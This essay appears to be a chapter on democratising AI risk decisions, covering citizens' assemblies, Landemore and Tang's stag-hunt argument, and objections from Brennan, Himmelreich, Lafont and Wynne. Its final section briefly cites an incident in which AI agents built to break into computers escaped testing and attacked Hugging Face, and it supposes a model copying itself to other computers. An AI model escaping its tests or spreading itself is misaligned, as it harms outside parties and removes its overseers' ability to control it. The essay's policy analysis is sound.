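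The later book version of *Democratising Risk* gives three reasons why choosing which risks to take should be democratic. One is that avoiding extinction is a project for the whole species, so anyone who excludes some people's views needs a compelling argument. This principle gives a say both to patients waiting for a cure and to people who never use AI, but it does not specify how much each group's risk should count.

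Cremer and Kemp also think that diverse groups make fewer mistakes. They cite Lu Hong and Scott Page's result that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of individually better ones who think alike. The proof assumes that members can recognise a better answer once somebody finds it. That assumption is reasonable for many practical problems, but much less so for the AI safety dispute, where the two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise never agreed on which answer was better.

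Their remaining reason is that voters restrain extreme policies that could kill them. As evidence, they point out that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war. But voters can see a famine, and they may not notice a danger that shows up mainly in companies' test results. This restraint also does not protect people who cannot vote, such as future generations.

### A global assembly to set the pace

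Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, want a citizens' assembly representing all of humanity to help slow AI development. Hélène Landemore is a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador. Earlier, in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) thought a global assembly could counter the AI race between countries. They reported that organisers were already setting one up, with climate as its first subject.

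Landemore and Tang describe a race among American companies inside a larger race between the United States and China. The companies and American officials use the larger race as their main argument against binding rules, saying that China will win if America slows down.

Landemore and Tang compare the race to a "stag hunt", after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but each could leave to catch a hare alone. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter goes after the hare only if he stops trusting the others. Many people instead think of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the others do.

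Suppose a company gains 10 from a slowdown that everyone joins, 6 from racing whatever the others do, and nothing from slowing down while a rival races. It should slow down only if it sees more than a 60% chance that all its rivals will too. With five rivals, each independently 90% likely to keep the agreement, that chance is 59%, so the company races even though everyone would prefer the slowdown. If inspections made each rival 95% likely to keep the agreement, the chance would be 77% and the company would slow down.

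Landemore and Tang therefore look for assurance instead of a world power that could force everyone to comply. They think assurance requires verification and a witness whom every side believes. The independent evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could supply some of that verification. But evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own thresholds will not reassure a rival government, though an assembly independent of companies and governments might.

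The argument fails if the race is not a stag hunt. A government that expects a lead in AI to bring lasting military dominance might race even if it were certain that others would slow down. A government that doubts the danger also has no reason to prefer the slowdown. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed the September warnings as exaggerated and that China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering. These reactions don't show whether the race is a stag hunt, because a government that prefers a joint slowdown would also race if it distrusted the other. But they suggest that inspections alone would not be enough.

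It is also unclear why an assembly would make a good witness. Its members could not tell whether a company was secretly training a model, so they would depend on inspectors, and governments might prefer to hear from the inspectors directly. The Korea Times describes a plan in which governments, companies and independent evaluators build the means of verification, which would eventually lead to binding rules and an international enforcement body.

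A citizens' assembly might contribute more by proposing how dangerous a model must be before everyone stops development, since the US and Chinese governments may each distrust a threshold the other suggests. This would work only if the Chinese government let organisers select Chinese members freely and the US government believed it had done so.

A month earlier, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore had proposed a quicker start. AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do for them and what it should never do, which could produce draft principles within months. People would then revise the draft in online discussions with each other, and later in national assemblies and a global one. Landemore concedes that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, and that chatbots' values are often more extreme than those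 of the people surveyed in 88 countries.

The finished principles would have no more legal force than the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which, she notes, many signatories violate daily. Governments could still unite behind the principles. But a company that needs to be 60% sure of all its rivals would be unwise to rely on a declaration that many of them might ignore.

### Whether citizens are competent to decide

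Jason Brennan objects to giving citizens this much power. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he argues that nobody should have to live under important decisions made by an incompetent body. A defendant convicted by a jury that ignored the evidence has a legitimate complaint, even if the court selected the jury properly. Brennan thinks that people harmed by an ignorant electorate have the same complaint. A referendum on whether training can make AI safe would be a good example of the problem, since so few Americans know how a chatbot produces an answer.

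One reply, from David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008), is that knowing more than other people doesn't give anyone the right to rule them. Brennan can accept this, because denying power to the incompetent is different from handing it to experts. His principle also implies that AI company executives should not decide alone whether their products are safe enough, just as a court would remove a juror who owned shares in the defendant's business.

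Brennan's objection is weaker when the question is how much risk to accept, because nobody is an expert on that. He could reply that people need facts to apply their values, and that mistaken beliefs about how AI works could lead them to accept a danger they would otherwise reject.

He has suggested letting everyone vote and also take a short test of basic knowledge. Statisticians would then estimate how a public with the same mix of ages, incomes and so on would have voted if everyone had done well in the test. But somebody has to choose the questions. In Field's survey, specialists who knew about instrumental convergence were slightly more worried, so including a question on it could push the estimate towards stricter policy, and omitting it could push the other way.

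Johannes Himmelreich's *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023) has a different target. He accepts that AI needs democratic control but opposes asking more people to take part in more decisions about it. He argues, among other things, that

- many uses of AI do not need special democratic approval,
- public participation duplicates the work of existing institutions,
- it takes time and money, which can create injustices of its own, and
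- participants may overlook important moral problems.

He would rather make the agencies that carry out public decisions more democratic.

The first objection is convincing for an AI system that recommends films, but not for one that could kill people who have never used it. The time required is a better argument against holding public meetings about everything than against holding one assembly of 60 people.

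The claim that participation is redundant is harder to assess. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. The Democrats won large majorities in the November midterms, but an AI bill would probably still need 60 votes in the Senate. If the president vetoed it, it would need 67 votes there and 290 in the House. Existing institutions can therefore block what most voters say they want. Himmelreich could reply that an assembly can't override a veto either, and that the remedy is to fix the institutions. Some citizens might agree with him. Rose cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or the industry to handle AI safeguards.

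### The people the lottery leaves out

Cristina Lafont makes the opposite objection, that assemblies give most citizens too little power. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that if an assembly makes the decision, everyone else has to defer to it blindly. Its members may resemble the public at first, but the briefings are meant to change their minds. If 60 people decide after a week of evidence that AI development should stop, a citizen who wasn't there can't tell whether she would have reached the same view. *AI and democratic publics* compares such groups to "lossy representations", copies that lose some of the original, as a compressed photograph does.

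Supporters reply that somebody always has to decide for others. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* points out that people can't all take part in every decision, and that selection by lottery lets them take turns. This is reasonable in a small town, but in a global assembly of 150 members, each of the world's 8 billion people would have about a 1 in 53 million chance of a seat, not much better than an average American voter's chance of deciding a presidential election. Even a new assembly every week for 80 years would give each person only about a 1 in 13,000 chance of serving.

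People also defer to legislators, but they can vote legislators out, whereas assembly members leave when the assembly ends. In response, Landemore proposes combining assemblies with referendums where possible. Everyone would then have a final say, and voters with little reason to study the question could use the assembly's report as a cue. Lafont does not object to an assembly that tries to persuade other citizens and leaves the decision to them, as the Oregon panels do.

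### What people without qualifications can contribute

The division of labour also assumes that ordinary people have little to add on technical matters. The sociologist Brian Wynne challenged this assumption with a study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, rain left radioactive caesium on their hills. The government at first restricted sheep sales for three weeks because its scientists expected the contamination to fade quickly, but some restrictions lasted for years.

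The scientists had relied on their knowledge of clay soils, which bind caesium. In the hills' acid, peaty soil, the plants that sheep ate could still absorb it. The farmers also knew things about their animals that the scientists did not. When researchers fenced sheep into pens for an experiment, farmers said that animals used to open hills would not thrive there, and the researchers eventually abandoned the experiment. Wynne concluded that experts can build mistaken assumptions about local conditions into their advice, and that people who live with those conditions may notice the mistakes.

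Harry Collins and Robert Evans accepted the story but drew a narrower lesson in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). In their view, the farmers were experts on sheep and hills without formal qualifications, and an office worker from London would have had nothing to add. They would let anyone with relevant experience contribute to the technical side of a dispute and leave the political side to all citizens. They also describe an intermediate skill, which is knowing enough to talk sensibly with specialists without being able to do their work. This usually takes long immersion in a field, so an assembly member is unlikely to acquire it in four days.

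On this view, a nurse who uses an AI system to monitor patients, or a programmer who supervises AI agents every day, might notice failures that testers miss. A randomly selected assembly would include such people only by chance, so organisers would do better to invite them as witnesses. Nobody has experience of AI systems much more capable than today's, so no group has first-hand knowledge, like that of the Cumbrian farmers, about whether people can control such systems. Specialists know far more about current models, but they also have to extrapolate from them.

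Wynne replied in 2003 that Collins and Evans let experts define the question. For example, a company might ask whether its model passes a set of tests, while citizens want to know whether the company should build the model at all. The Cambridge board gives Wynne some support, since some of its members asked whether test results would hold up in ordinary laboratories. Collins and Evans could fairly say that specialists still had to answer that question. If the Cambridge board is a good guide, ordinary citizens are most useful on technical matters when they ask a question that specialists have overlooked.

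### Four tasks for an assembly

In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Xiyue (2026) divides AI governance into four tasks: stating values, diagnosing a technical incident, choosing an emergency response, and reviewing whether institutions acted legitimately. Xiyue would have assemblies state values and review legitimacy, leave diagnosis to specialists, and let citizens set limits on emergency action in advance. The attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of this scheme.

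Before the attack, an assembly could have decided how much risk a company may impose on outsiders when it tests agents that can break into computers. Members would not have needed to know how the agents worked. But a limit such as a 1% chance of harm is useful only if testers can estimate that chance, and the testers would have to decide how much evidence the estimate needed.

The French climate convention, Xiyue's own example of stating values, also doesn't fit well, because its members chose means as well as aims. Macron had already set the target for cutting emissions, and the members mostly proposed ways to reach it, though they did have to decide who should bear the costs.

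The case for leaving diagnosis to specialists is the strongest of the four. Finding out how the agents escaped required people who could read technical records quickly, and some of what they found might have been dangerous to share with an assembly. Values still affect the conclusion. Investigators who blame a badly written test will recommend better tests, while those who blame an unintended goal may recommend delaying the next model. Citizens therefore have good reason to care who appoints the investigators, even if they can't make the diagnosis themselves.

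In an emergency, officials can't wait for an assembly to meet. Citizens could decide beforehand, for example, that the government may order a company to switch off a model for seven days before a court reviews the order. Such limits matter because, as Cremer and Kemp point out, governments have often kept or abused powers they acquired in a crisis. The United States passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died under governments that used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the disasters' severity. This could be because governments that are coping badly use more emergency powers.

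Limits set in advance may not suit the emergency that occurs. A seven-day limit would be too short if copies of a model had already spread to other computers. Someone also has to decide how sure officials must be before they act, which means weighing false alarms against missed dangers, as testers do when they set a pass mark.

Citizens already judge technical conduct when they serve on juries. A jury can decide whether a surgeon acted reasonably after hearing from other surgeons, and a citizens' assembly could decide in the same way whether OpenAI's precautions were reasonable given what it knew. The assembly would need the specialists' diagnosis first, as well as access to the company's records.

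Members would also already know how a famous incident turned out. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found in 1988 that people judge the same decision more harshly when they learn that it turned out badly. For less famous incidents, organisers could show members the company's plans and ask for a judgement before revealing what happened.

Xiyue's post doesn't say who decides which task a question belongs to. A company could keep citizens from deciding its release threshold by calling it a technical matter, and a campaign group could demand a vote on a test result by calling it a matter of values. An assembly would therefore need the power to question its own agenda, and it would need advisers who can explain which choices the experts have already made.
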